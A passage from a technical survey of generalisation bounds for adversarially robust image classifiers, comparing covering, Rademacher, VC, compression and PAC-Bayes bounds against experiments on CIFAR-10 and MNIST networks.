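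The repair also explains why the robust bound uses the entrywise $\ell_1$ norm. To get the smaller sum of row lengths, the later clean proof rescales each coordinate by its size across the training data. An attacker changes those sizes, so a robust proof has no fixed data to rescale by. If the proof instead covered the matrices directly under a limit on their row lengths, a single row could be any vector up to the allowed length, and the logarithm of the covering number for a ball of such vectors is of order $m$. Bartlett and colleagues mention a similar obstacle in the first version of their paper, where a bound using the Frobenius norm would have an extra dimension factor even if the data matrix were the identity.

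### Comparing the two covers at width 1,000

The 2026 paper of Xiao and colleagues states its bound in Frobenius norms, but the same proof works with a cover of each layer's weight matrices in spectral distance. The resulting bound has the same expression $B_\varepsilon s_1\cdots s_L/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ in front as the 2024 bound, but $m\sqrt{L\log(3L)}$ replaces the sum. This factor can be smaller or larger than the sum, depending on the matrices.

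The calculation below also does not come from either paper. It assumes $L=3$ square layers of width $m=1{,}000$, each with spectral norm 1, and ignores constants and logarithms of $m$ and $n$.

| Weight matrices | Entrywise $\ell_1$ norm | Uniform-cover factor | Spectral weight-cover factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Gaussian | 12,600 | 66,000 | 2,600 |
| Identity | 1,000 | 5,200 | 2,600 |
| 100 entries equal to 1, no two in the same row or column | 100 | 520 | 2,600 |
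| One entry equal to 1 | 1 | 5.2 | 2,600 |

For dense Gaussian matrices, the weight-cover bound, which includes $m$ explicitly, is about 25 times smaller than the uniform-cover bound, which does not. Widening the layers increases the gap, since the uniform-cover factor grows like $m^{1.5}$ and the weight-cover factor like $m$. Including the logarithms omitted from the table would make the uniform-cover bound even larger.

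Maurey's lemma works poorly here because the matrices are dense. By the lemma's count, approximating one of these Gaussian matrices to within a Frobenius distance of 1, which is as large as the matrix's spectral norm, takes about 160 million draws. The matrix has only one million entries, so approximating each entry separately is more efficient.

For very sparse matrices the order reverses. The uniform cover gives the smaller factor when $a_j/s_j$ is below $m\sqrt{\log(3L)}/L$ in every layer, which is about 494 here. The identity matrix is not sparse enough, even though 99.9% of its entries are zero. For networks whose layers stay close to a known matrix, such as residual networks, Bartlett and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the $\ell_1$ norm of the difference between the weights and a fixed reference matrix. If the reference is the identity, a layer equal to the identity counts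 as zero. This also works under attack in the repaired proof, because one can add the reference matrix to every element of the cover.

A proof can also use the smaller cover for each layer separately, which helps when a network mixes sparse and dense layers. But with $n=50{,}000$, the bounds for the first three rows are vacuous under either cover. No margin in these networks exceeds $B_\varepsilon$, so each bound is at least the factor divided by $\sqrt n\approx224$. This gives 2.3 even for the sparse third row, before any constants.

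Counting the weights more carefully makes little difference here. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses the fact that a network computes the same function if the units in a hidden layer are reordered, or if a unit's incoming weights are scaled up and its outgoing weights scaled down by the same factor. The resulting covers measure distance by the largest difference at any input, so they also apply to robust losses, for the same reason as in the repaired proof. In the example above, the scaling symmetry removes 2,000 of the three million dimensions, one for each hidden unit. The reorderings reduce the logarithm of the cover's size, which is in the millions, by about 12,000.

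### What "nearly identical" means

Xiao and colleagues conclude from their theorem that "the complexity of standard and robust generalization is nearly identical". This is correct for these upper bounds. If the norm limits and $\gamma$ stay the same, the attack changes the bound only by replacing the length of the clean inputs with the length of the attacked inputs. With the rough CIFAR-10 figures used earlier, an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $8/255$ raises the length from 27.7 to at most 29.4, so the bound increases by about 6%.

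The lower bound that Bartlett and colleagues prove for clean complexity contains the product of spectral norms and the length of the data, but no correction factor for the other norms. In the dense Gaussian example, even the better of the two upper bounds is therefore thousands of times larger than the lower bound. The clean and robust complexities could differ greatly within that range, even though their upper bounds are nearly the same.

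Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, directly bounds the difference between adversarial and standard Rademacher complexity. Chu finds it counter-intuitive that existing bounds for deep networks grow with width and depth, since a network's Lipschitz constant already limits how much an attack can raise its loss. The new bound depends instead on how fast the loss can grow as an input moves away from a training point, and it has no explicit width, depth or input diameter term. In experiments on a real classification dataset, Chu found that the difference did not increase sharply with width, depth or dimension. The bound can still depend on width indirectly, because wider trained networks may have steeper losses.

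Chu's approach also gives up the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate in exchange for an attack budget of order $n^{-1/d}$. For CIFAR-10, with $n=50{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.996, and halving it would take about $10^{925}$ times as many images. The approach is therefore more useful for comparing the two complexities than for showing that either one is small.

The adversarially trained VGG-19 of Xiao and colleagues has a generalisation gap of 26 percentage points on clean CIFAR-10 images and 59 points on attacked ones. Both figures come from the same network, so the weight norms are identical, and at equal $\gamma$ the two upper bounds differ by only a few per cent. Attacked images have smaller margins, and choosing a smaller $\gamma$ to fit them would raise the robust bound. But the margins are inputs to the theorem, so it can't be used to predict how much an attack will shrink them.

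## Do the bounds track the gaps of trained networks?

A bound guarantees something about a particular network if its value is below 1. It can also help to compare networks or training methods if it rises and falls with the measured gap, even when its value is enormous. Neither property implies the other. A bound of 0.9 for every network would be a valid guarantee but no help in ranking them. If a bound were instead a million times the gap, it would rank networks perfectly, but its values would be too large to guarantee anything.

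Testing whether a bound tracks the gap requires many networks and varied conditions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) made 1.6 million ranking comparisons with 24 measures on networks trained without attacks. Every measure failed under some conditions, including those that did well on average. *Position* (2025) adds that modest changes to a network's size, optimiser or stopping rule barely affect how well it generalises, so a measure that varies widely under such changes is unlikely to capture what drives generalisation.

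### Putting measured norms into the bound

Xiao and colleagues compared the factors in their 2026 bound with the gaps of 88 VGG networks, trained on up to 50,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The $\ell_\infty$ attack had radius $8/255$ and took 20 steps in training and 40 in testing. They set $\gamma$ to the 5th percentile of the training margins, using attacked images for the adversarially trained networks. The part of the bound that depends on training is then

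$$W=\frac{\prod_j\|W_j\|_F}{\gamma}.$$

Adversarial training gave a larger $W$ than standard training for every architecture on both datasets. It also gave smaller margins, but on CIFAR-10 most were between 4 and 9, so the norms account for nearly all of the variation in $W$.

For an adversarially trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the smallest value Xiao and colleagues found was $6.01\times10^{12}$, compared with $1.90\times10^{12}$ after standard training. They call these figures weight norms, but they are probably values of $W$, because the norms fell steadily as weight decay increased, yet the reported minimum is at an intermediate setting. That makes sense only if the figures include the margin.

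The usual VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 has about 15 million weights, so $P/n$ is about 300. With the multi-class constant of 48, attacked inputs of length 29.4 and a depth of 16, the bound on the robust gap is

$$2\times48\times29.4\times\sqrt{300\,\log 48}\times6.01\times10^{12}\approx6\times10^{17}.$$

If the reported figure is the norm product before division by the margin, the bound is still around $10^{17}$. Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of norm-based bounds is that they are too large. Their own figure of $10^9$ is much lower because it covers only the norm products they plot, before multiplication by the other factors.

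This is mainly due to the product of Frobenius norms, not the attack. A product of a dozen or more norms is very large even when each norm is moderate. For example, sixteen layers with a norm of 6 each give about $3\times10^{12}$. Even for the network trained without attacks, the clean bound of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir is of order $10^{12}$.

For the same VGG-16, the version of the bound with the norms inside a logarithm gives about 2,600, which is still vacuous but far below the original $6\times10^{17}$. Replacing the adversarially trained network's $W$ with the smaller one from standard training lowers this new bound by only 1.5%, whereas it divides the original bound by more than 3. The new bound is therefore almost useless for comparing the two networks, and any evidence that norms track the gap concerns the original bound.

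Chu makes a similar calculation for a network the size of GPT-3 (depth 96, width 12,288) and a billion training examples. The factor $m\sqrt{L\log L}/\sqrt n$ is about 8.1. Chu contrasts it with $n^{-1/d}\approx0.998$, the corresponding factor in the concave-certificate approach. Both factors must still be multiplied by a product of weight norms, so 0.998 gives no useful guarantee either unless that product is small.

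### A radius factor and a weight-norm factor

Xiao and colleagues use their bound to explain why the gap is so large after adversarial training. They split the clean and robust bounds into $W$ and a factor that does not depend on training:

$$C_{\text{std}}=\frac{B\sqrt L}{\sqrt n},\qquad C_{\text{adv}}=\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,m\sqrt{L\log L}}{\sqrt n}.$$

They then treat each gap as proportional to the matching product. Their main example is VGG-19 on CIFAR-10:

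| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45% | $C_{\text{std}}W_{\text{std}}$ |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34% | $C_{\text{std}}W_{\text{adv}}$ |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90% | $C_{\text{adv}}W_{\text{adv}}$ |

On this account, larger weight norms raise the clean gap from 10.45% to 26.34%, and the attack raises the gap further to 58.90%. Xiao and colleagues consider the second increase unavoidable because $C_{\text{adv}}$ grows with the radius, but they think better training might reduce the first.

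The order of the three gaps is weak evidence for this explanation, because any two factors greater than 1 would produce the same order and an upper bound does not have to be proportional to the quantity it bounds. Assuming proportionality gives a sharper test. The robust gap of the adversarially trained network is 2.2 times its clean gap, so $C_{\text{adv}}/C_{\text{std}}$ should also be about 2.2. Since $m$ counts the input as a layer, it is at least 3,072, and the ratio is above 5,000.

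Almost all of that ratio is the factor $m\sqrt{\log L}$, which appears because the clean and robust bounds are proved differently. At $\varepsilon=0$ the clean and robust gaps are identical, but the ratio is still above 5,000. In the 2024 uniform-cover bound the ratio is about 1.06, too small to explain the measured 2.2. So neither comparison supports the claim that a radius factor in the complexity doubles the gap. The margins are a more likely explanation, because attacks shrink them by different amounts on training and test images.

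The evidence for the weight-norm factor is better, because adversarial training raised both $W$ and the clean gap. But the two do not rise together across architectures. From VGG-11 to VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the norm products grow roughly a thousandfold or more, while the gaps stay in much the same range. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks naturally have larger norms, and compare standard and adversarial training only within each architecture.

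The norm products are several orders of magnitude larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained VGG-19 reached only 21% robust accuracy with all 50,000 training images, so its gap can't exceed 79 points, compared with 59 on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues consider the dataset too small to train these networks well and don't infer a trend in the norms from it.

A more direct test is to change the norms deliberately with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. Adding it to adversarial training reduced both the norm product and the robust gap in VGG-16 and VGG-19. As the penalty rose from 0.001 to 0.009 in VGG-16, the gap was smallest at penalties between about 0.003 and 0.007. Training error rose over the same range, however, and at 0.009 the network learned nothing, with 90% error on both training and test images.

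Part of the smaller gap therefore comes from a worse fit to the training data. Xiao and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 for most of their experiments, which they had found best for robust accuracy. The values that gave the smallest gaps were 6 to 14 times larger. Choosing the weight decay by minimising the gap would therefore produce a less robust network.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks with small norms can't fit the attacked training images, so training leads to larger weights that generalise poorly. This agrees with the earlier calculation for linear classifiers, but they present it as a hypothesis that would need much larger experiments to confirm.

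### Dimension, width and depth on MNIST

Yin and colleagues used MNIST to test two consequences of their linear theorem: that limiting the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights should help under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, and that robust generalisation should get harder as $d$ grows. They trained ten-class linear classifiers on random samples of 1,000 images, so that the gaps would be easy to see, and repeated each setting ten times. A stronger $\ell_1$ penalty reduced the robust gap. It also did so in a four-layer ReLU network trained on all of MNIST, with projected gradient descent as the attack.

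They varied the dimension $d$ by comparing the original 784-pixel images with versions of 196 and 3,136 pixels, keeping each image's $\ell_2$ norm fixed. They enlarged an image by replacing each pixel of value $a$ with four pixels of value $a/2$. The gap grew with $d$, as the theorem suggests.

This experiment can't separate the effect of dimension from the effect of the radius. Suppose a linear classifier puts weight $w$ on a pixel of value $a$ in the original image. The enlarged image has four copies of that pixel, each of value $\frac a2$, and a weight of $\frac w2$ on each copy gives the same score, since $4\times\frac a2\times\frac w2=aw$. The $\ell_1$ norm of the weights doubles, because $4\times\frac{|w|}2=2|w|$, and no other way of dividing the weight gives a smaller norm. The attack therefore subtracts twice as much from the margin. Training a linear classifier against an attack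 of radius $\varepsilon$ on the enlarged images is exactly the same problem as training it against an attack of radius $2\varepsilon$ on the originals.

The result is consistent with the theorem, whose added term contains $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ and also doubles when $d$ quadruples. But it doesn't show that extra pixels are harmful in themselves, because enlarging the images would have no effect if the attack shrank in proportion to the pixel values.

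Chu ran a related experiment and found the opposite trend. The experiment also used 1,000 MNIST images and ten runs per setting, but its classifier was a convolutional network with a baseline depth of 4 and width of 1,024. Chu varied the width, the depth from 2 to 6, and the input size from 196 to 3,136 pixels, under $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with width or depth, and it was larger for 196 pixels than for 3,136. In many cases the gap was a concave function of the attack radius, rising quickly at first and then more slowly.

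The two findings on dimension don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in more than the number of pixels. A convolutional filter of fixed size covers a smaller part of a larger image, and linear classifiers have no such filters. The outcome also depends on whether resizing keeps the image norm or the range of pixel values fixed. As the image grows, a given $\ell_\infty$ radius becomes larger relative to the pixel values only when the norm is fixed.

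Chu's attacks were also weaker, since each used a single gradient step. The true robust gaps could behave differently from the gaps measured under these attacks.

The results for width and depth are nevertheless evidence that the explicit factor $m\sqrt{L\log L}$ does not describe trained networks. Doubling the width doubles $m$, but the gap did not increase comparably. The concave curves are weaker evidence about the theory. The bounds are linear in $\varepsilon$ for fixed weight norms, but training finds different weights at each radius, and a gap that can't exceed 1 has to level off eventually.

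### Ranking more than a thousand networks

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) ran a much broader test. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $8/255$, varying eight settings: the architecture (a ResNet-18 or one of two wide ResNets), the training method, the number of attack steps, the optimiser, the batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. Under a ten-step attack, the robust gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points. They also examined more than 100 models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks.

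They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$, which compares every pair of networks. It is 1 if the network with the larger measure always has the larger gap, $-1$ if it always has the smaller gap, and 0 if the measure does no better than a coin flip. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$. The table gives $\tau$ over all the networks, and its average over groups of networks that differ in only one setting:

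| Measure | All networks | Only architecture differs | Only training method differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.15 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Number of parameters | −0.03 | 0.05 | – |
| Input-gradient norm, clean images | −0.42 | −0.36 | −0.29 |
| Cross-entropy, attacked training images | −0.78 | −0.59 | −0.85 |
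| Probability margin, attacked training images | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

The product of Frobenius norms, the main factor in the weight-cover bound, orders about 59% of all pairs correctly. The product of spectral norms, which appears in the clean bound of Bartlett and colleagues and in the uniform-cover bound, does slightly worse than chance. The path norm, which combines the products of weights along every route through the network, is the best of the norm-based measures and orders about two thirds of pairs correctly. These scores are for the norms alone, without division by the margin, so they test only the largest factor in each bound.

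The Frobenius product does much better when only the training method differs, ordering about 74% of pairs correctly. The VGG study made the same comparison, between standard and adversarial training within each architecture. When only the architecture differs, the correlation nearly vanishes, which is consistent with the results for VGG networks of different depths. Fixing the architecture and letting everything else vary raises the Frobenius product's $\tau$ from 0.18 to 0.37, which still leaves nearly a third of pairs in the wrong order. Kim and colleagues conclude that norm-based measures are informative only when the architecture is fixed.

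The best predictors of the gap were the cross-entropy loss and the probability margin on attacked training images. A lower loss and a larger average margin both went with a larger gap, and the probability margin ordered about 90% of pairs correctly. Both measures mainly reflect how closely a network fits its attacked training data. Part of the correlation is almost automatic, because a closer fit makes a larger gap possible.

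The margin's correlation with the gap also has the opposite sign to the one the bounds suggest, since a larger $\gamma$ lowers the complexity term. But the inverse of the margin on attacked training images had a correlation of 0.35 with the gap, which is in the expected direction. So whether larger margins go with smaller gaps depends on how one measures the margin.

Kim and colleagues emphasise the norm of the input gradient most, which measures how quickly the loss changes as the input moves. Networks with larger gradients tended to have smaller gaps, whereas a bound based on a Lipschitz constant grows with the steepness of the loss. One possible reason is that a network very confident about its training images has an almost flat loss around them, even if the loss is steep elsewhere. Confidence can't be the whole explanation, though, because the relationship persisted after they accounted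 for average cross-entropy.

The correlations varied widely between groups of networks, and no measure was reliable in all of them. Some relationships appeared only under particular conditions. For example, a measure of decision-boundary thickness tracked the gap strongly under plain adversarial training but had a correlation of −0.02 over all networks. Some of the reported spread arises because the number of attack steps had only two options. A comparison that varies only this setting gives either 1 or −1, so an average of 0.62 implies a standard deviation of about 0.79.

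Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, propose a measure that combines weight norms with the curvature of the loss. For each layer they multiply the squared Frobenius norm by the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to that layer's weights. The index is the sum over layers of the square roots of these products:

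$$\sum_j\sqrt{\|W_j\|_F^2\,\operatorname{tr}(H_j)}.$$

If one layer's weights double and another's halve so that the network computes the same function, the index stays the same because the norms and curvatures change in opposite directions. The index also sums over layers, which avoids the huge products that make the Frobenius bound large.

Xu and Zhang report a strong correlation between the index and the robust gap. The index is not an upper bound on the gap, because their derivation approximates the loss by a quadratic and leaves out one term, which they assume moves with another. They follow networks during adversarial training, which is a narrower test than ranking 1,344 networks trained in different ways.

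## Bounds that depend on the learning method: compression, PAC-Bayes and stability

A Rademacher bound has to hold for every network in a class fixed in advance, so one network with a large generalisation gap loosens the bound for all the others, even if training would never find that network. Other approaches in learning theory are designed to avoid this problem. Compression bounds apply to learners whose output depends on only a few training examples. PAC-Bayes bounds are tighter for networks that tolerate noise in their weights, and stability bounds apply to training methods whose output depends little on any single example.

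### Counting robust mistakes

The VC dimension of a class of binary classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line that predict 1 when $x\ge a$ have VC dimension 1, because no threshold labels the left of two points 1 and the right 0. Half-spaces (linear classifiers with an offset) in $d$ dimensions have VC dimension $d+1$. Without an attacker, a class is learnable from a finite sample on every data distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and it is then enough to pick a classifier in the class with the fewest training mistakes.

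Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, define an adversarial VC dimension as the largest number of labelled examples on which classifiers in the class can produce every pattern of robust mistakes. They prove that for half-spaces in $\mathbb{R}^d$ it is still $d+1$ under any $\ell_p$ attack of finite radius.

To prove this, we scale each weight vector $a$ to dual norm 1, so that $y(a\cdot x-b)$ is the signed distance from an example to the boundary in the attack norm. This distance is linear in $a$ and $b$, so for $N$ examples the possible lists of distances lie in a linear space of dimension at most $d+1$. If $N>d+1$, some nonzero vector $v$ is perpendicular to that space, and we can choose its sign so that its entries sum to at least zero. A half-space makes a robust mistake on an example when the signed distance is at most $\varepsilon$,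 so we subtract $\varepsilon$ from every distance. The inner product of the new list with $v$ is $-\varepsilon\sum_iv_i$, which is at most zero. A half-space that was robustly correct exactly where $v_i>0$ would make this inner product positive, so no half-space produces that pattern.

An attack therefore doesn't increase the number of examples that the VC guarantee requires for half-spaces. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, clean learning takes one example and robust learning takes about $\sqrt d$. The two results are compatible because the VC guarantee covers the hardest distribution, which requires on the order of $d$ examples even without an attacker.

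The adversarial dimension can also be smaller than the ordinary one. If the attacker can change ten coordinates without limit, a half-space can be robust only if it doesn't depend on them, so the dimension falls by ten. It can be much larger too. Cullina and colleagues take points with integer coordinates and classifiers that output $+1$ at a single point and $-1$ everywhere else. No classifier outputs $+1$ at two points, so the VC dimension is 1. Consider an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 1 and $d$ examples with label $-1$, where example $i$ has $-1$ in coordinate $i$ and $1$ in all the others. If the point where a classifier outputs $+1$ has only zeros and ones as coordinates, the attacker can move example $i$ to that point exactly when the point's $i$-th coordinate is 0. The $2^d$ such classifiers produce all $2^d$ patterns of robust mistakes, so the adversarial dimension is at least $d$.

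### A class that no learner inside it can learn

If a class has a large adversarial dimension, robust training error can be a poor guide to robust test error for some of its members, but some other learning method might still succeed. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, found that this depends on whether the learner is proper, meaning it must output a member of the class, or improper, meaning it may output any function.

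Their counterexample for a sample of size $n$ starts with $3n$ points, spaced so that the attacker's regions around them do not overlap. For each choice of $n$ of these points, the class contains one classifier, which outputs $-1$ at one location inside the region around each chosen point and $+1$ everywhere else. No two classifiers share a $-1$ location, so the VC dimension is at most 1. If the true label is always $+1$, an attacker can make each classifier err on its $n$ chosen points but not on the other $2n$.

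Let the data distribution be uniform over $2n$ of the points, all with label $+1$. The classifier whose private locations all lie near the $n$ points that never occur has zero robust error. A proper learner must find this classifier from $n$ examples, but the sample does not show which unseen points can occur. Every classifier in the class fails on $n$ points, so even a learner that avoids failing on the points it has seen must guess which $n$ of at least $2n$ others to fail on. For some choice of the $2n$ points in the distribution, the learner's expected robust error is at least 1/4, and its robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues then combine the constructions for all sample sizes into a single class, still of VC dimension at most 1, that no proper learner can learn from any finite number of examples.

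The problem is trivial if the learner can output a predictor outside the class. At most one of these classifiers outputs $-1$ at any location, so the majority vote of any three outputs $+1$ everywhere, which is perfect on this distribution.

### Compression

Voting also works in general. Montasser and colleagues prove that an improper learner can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension, under any attack. They use a compression argument, which applies when a fixed rule can rebuild the learner's output from only $q$ of the $n$ training examples. If the rebuilt classifier has no robust mistakes on the whole training set, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its robust error is at most

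$$\frac{q\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n-q}.$$

For any fixed choice of the $q$ examples, the other $n-q$ act as a fresh test set. A classifier with robust error above $\alpha$ makes no robust errors on that set with probability below $(1-\alpha)^{n-q}$, and a union bound covers all the choices, of which there are at most $n^q$. With $n=50{,}000$, $q=100$ and 99% confidence, this bounds the robust error by about 2.2%. The number of parameters and the radius do not appear in the formula.

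It is hard to find a robust fit that is determined by so few examples. Assume that some classifier in the class has zero robust error, and let $V$ be the VC dimension. The learner computes a robust fit to every subset of about $V$ training examples, which gives a finite pool of classifiers. It then groups the allowed perturbations of all training examples, treating two as the same if each classifier in the pool is either right on both or wrong on both, which leaves a finite list. By ordinary VC theory, for any weighting of this list, some classifier in the pool has weighted error below 1/3. Boosting, a standard method for combining weak classifiers, then produces a collection in which at least 5/9 of the members are right at every perturbed input. A small random selection from this collection still has a correct majority at every perturbed input.

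The selection needs about $V^*$ members, where $V^*$ is the dual VC dimension, obtained by exchanging the roles of points and classifiers. The vote therefore depends on about $VV^*$ examples, and reaching a robust error of $\alpha$ requires on the order of $VV^*/\alpha$ training examples, up to logarithmic factors. For half-spaces, $V^*$ is of the same order as $V$, but in general it can be nearly as large as $2^{V+1}$.

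This result shows what is possible in principle, but nobody could run the method on a modern network because it needs about $n^V$ robust fits. For overparameterised networks, $V$ can easily exceed $n$, which also makes the guarantee vacuous. The counterexample is highly artificial. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any neural network class of practical interest has such a gap between proper and improper learning, but they suggest trying ensembles instead of relying only on robust training error.

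Proper learners do better when the attacker has few options. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, allow at most $k$ perturbations of each input, of any kind. They bound the Rademacher complexity of a maximum over $k$ functions and find that an excess robust error of $\alpha$ takes on the order of

$$\frac{k\log(k)\,V+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha^2}$$

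examples. Their own learner outputs a random mixture of classifiers, computed by playing a repeated game against the attacker, but Montasser and colleagues point out that the analysis also covers a learner that simply minimises robust training error. With compression, they reduce the factor $k\log k$ to roughly $\log k$.

The difference is very large for images. If pixels take whole-number values, an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 8 on a CIFAR-10 image allows up to $17^{3072}$ perturbations, which is about $10^{3{,}780}$ and has a natural logarithm of about 8,700. Even the better bound therefore keeps a factor of order $d$, for the same reason that a factor of $\sqrt d$ appears when Mustafa, Lei and Kloft cover the perturbations.

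### PAC-Bayes: noise in the weights

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a network with random weights. The prior is a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data. The posterior $Q$ is a distribution chosen after training, and it may depend on the data. The gap between the average test and training errors of networks drawn from $Q$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/n}$, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the posterior is from the prior.

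To say something about a single trained network with weights $w$, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to every weight. If the prior is the same noise centred at zero, KL equals $\|w\|_2^2/(2s^2)$. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes the difference between any two class scores by less than $\gamma/2$, on every possible input. Whenever the original network makes a mistake, these noisy networks have a margin below $\gamma/2$. Whenever a noisy network has a margin that small on a training example, the original has a margin below $\gamma$. Putting the two together, the test error of the original network is at most its training margin error at level $\gamma$ plus

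$$4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

With $\|w\|_2=10$, $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, this penalty is 1.27 if the network tolerates noise of size 0.1 and 0.15 if it tolerates noise of size 1. The number of weights affects KL indirectly, through this tolerance. Gaussian noise of size $s$ in an $m\times m$ matrix has a spectral norm of about $2s\sqrt m$, so a wider network generally tolerates less noise per weight.

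Under attack, changing the weights can also change the worst input. The 2018 margin bounds of Farnia, Zhang and Tse avoid this problem by fixing the attack algorithm and, like the bound of Gao and Wang, assuming a gradient of size at least $\kappa$ everywhere. Their *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* covers smooth activations, which exclude the ReLU. Let $s_j$ be the spectral norm of layer $j$. For a single gradient step of $\ell_2$ length $\varepsilon$, the attack multiplies the main term of the bound by

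$$1+\frac\varepsilon\kappa\Bigl(\prod_{j=1}^Ls_j\Bigr)\sum_{j=1}^L\prod_{i=1}^js_i,$$

in addition to lengthening the inputs from $B$ to $B+\varepsilon$. For five layers with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\kappa=0.1$, this factor is 1.3 if every spectral norm is 1/2, 51 if every one is 1, and almost 20,000 if every one is 2. For an attack with several steps it can grow exponentially with their number.

The same work therefore proposes spectral normalisation, which caps the spectral norm of every layer. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the cap raised robust test accuracy by 9 points under the single-step attack and by 11 points under the iterated one. Test performance also improved in almost all the other experiments, on three datasets and several architectures. These experiments changed the norms deliberately, so they are better evidence for controlling spectral norms than the ranking study of Kim and colleagues,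 in which the product of the norms did slightly worse than chance. They do not test the formula, because many regularisers would both lower the norms and improve accuracy.

Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, removed both the fixed attack and the assumption about $\kappa$. They noticed that the proof doesn't need the outputs at the two worst inputs to be close, only the robust margins. To bound the change in those, they compare the two networks at one common perturbed input, as in the covering proofs. Let $F_j$ be the Frobenius norm of layer $j$, and let $B_\varepsilon$ be the length of the longest attacked input, at most $B+\varepsilon$ under an $\ell_2$ attack. For ReLU networks, the robust test error exceeds the fraction of training examples with robust margin at most $\gamma$ by at most a constant times

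$$\frac{B_\varepsilon\,L\sqrt{m\ln(Lm)}\;s_1\cdots s_L}{\gamma\sqrt n}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^L\frac{F_j^2}{s_j^2}},$$

leaving out a smaller term for the confidence level. At $\varepsilon=0$ this is the clean bound that Neyshabur and colleagues had proved by the same method. The radius enters only through $B_\varepsilon$, and a version for residual networks replaces each $s_j$ by $s_j+1$.

Each factor has a clear origin. The noise in $L$ layers must together stay within the margin, which gives the $L$, and the spectral norm of the noise gives the $\sqrt m$. Width also hides in $F_j/s_j$, which can be anywhere between 1 and $\sqrt m$. The table adds this bound to the earlier comparison for three layers of width 1,000 and spectral norm 1, again ignoring constants and logarithms of $m$ and $n$:

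| Weight matrices | PAC-Bayes factor | Uniform-cover factor | Spectral weight-cover factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Gaussian | 2,600 | 66,000 | 2,600 |
| Identity | 5,200 | 5,200 | 2,600 |
| 100 entries equal to 1, no two in the same row or column | 1,600 | 520 | 2,600 |
| One entry equal to 1 | 160 | 5.2 | 2,600 |

In 2023, Xiao and colleagues described their PAC-Bayes bound as tighter than all earlier norm-based robust bounds. It is also far tighter than the uniform-cover bound that followed a year later when the weight matrices are dense, as they usually are, but looser when they are very sparse.

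The bound is still vacuous for ordinary deep networks. Margins can't exceed $\sqrt2\,B_\varepsilon s_1\cdots s_L$, and $F_j$ is never below $s_j$, so the expression is at least $L^{1.5}\sqrt{m/(2n)}$ for any useful $\gamma$. With 16 fully connected layers of 512 units and 50,000 examples, that is about 4.6 whatever the weights are, before multiplying by the constant from the proof, which is above 40. Xiao and colleagues cite a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound from 2023 by Mustafa and others, but it applies to stochastic networks, which draw their weights at random, so it doesn't need the step from the noisy network back to one with fixed weights.

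### Correlated noise and the S2O penalty

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, extended the 2023 bound to noise that is correlated between weights. Their bound is smaller when the noise's correlation matrix has a larger determinant and when two related matrices, one for the rows of each layer and one for the columns, have smaller spectral norms. They conclude that training should reduce these correlations.

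The theory supports this less strongly than it may seem. In a PAC-Bayes proof, the analyst is free to choose the noise. A correlation matrix has ones on its diagonal, so its determinant is at most 1, with equality only when the noise is independent. Independent noise also minimises both spectral norms. The new bound is therefore smallest for independent noise, where it matches the bound Xiao and colleagues already had, up to constants and logarithms.

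The method also relies on several approximations to the theorem. Jin and colleagues estimate the correlations from the curvature of the loss, keep only the part that depends on the activations entering a layer, and penalise the size of a normalised inverse of their covariance. They do this only for the last layer to save time. The experiments therefore test whether such a penalty helps, and a moderate penalty does help on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-18 under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 8/255. The training and test columns use a 20-step attack, and AutoAttack is a stronger combination of four attacks.

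| Penalty weight | Training | Test | Gap | Test, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 9.56 | 47.1 |
| 0.05 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 8.17 | 48.5 |
| 0.1 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 6.39 | 48.3 |
| 0.2 | 60.27 | 54.59 | 5.68 | 47.8 |
| 0.3 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 5.12 | 46.5 |
| 0.4 | 58.41 | 52.92 | 5.49 | 46.7 |

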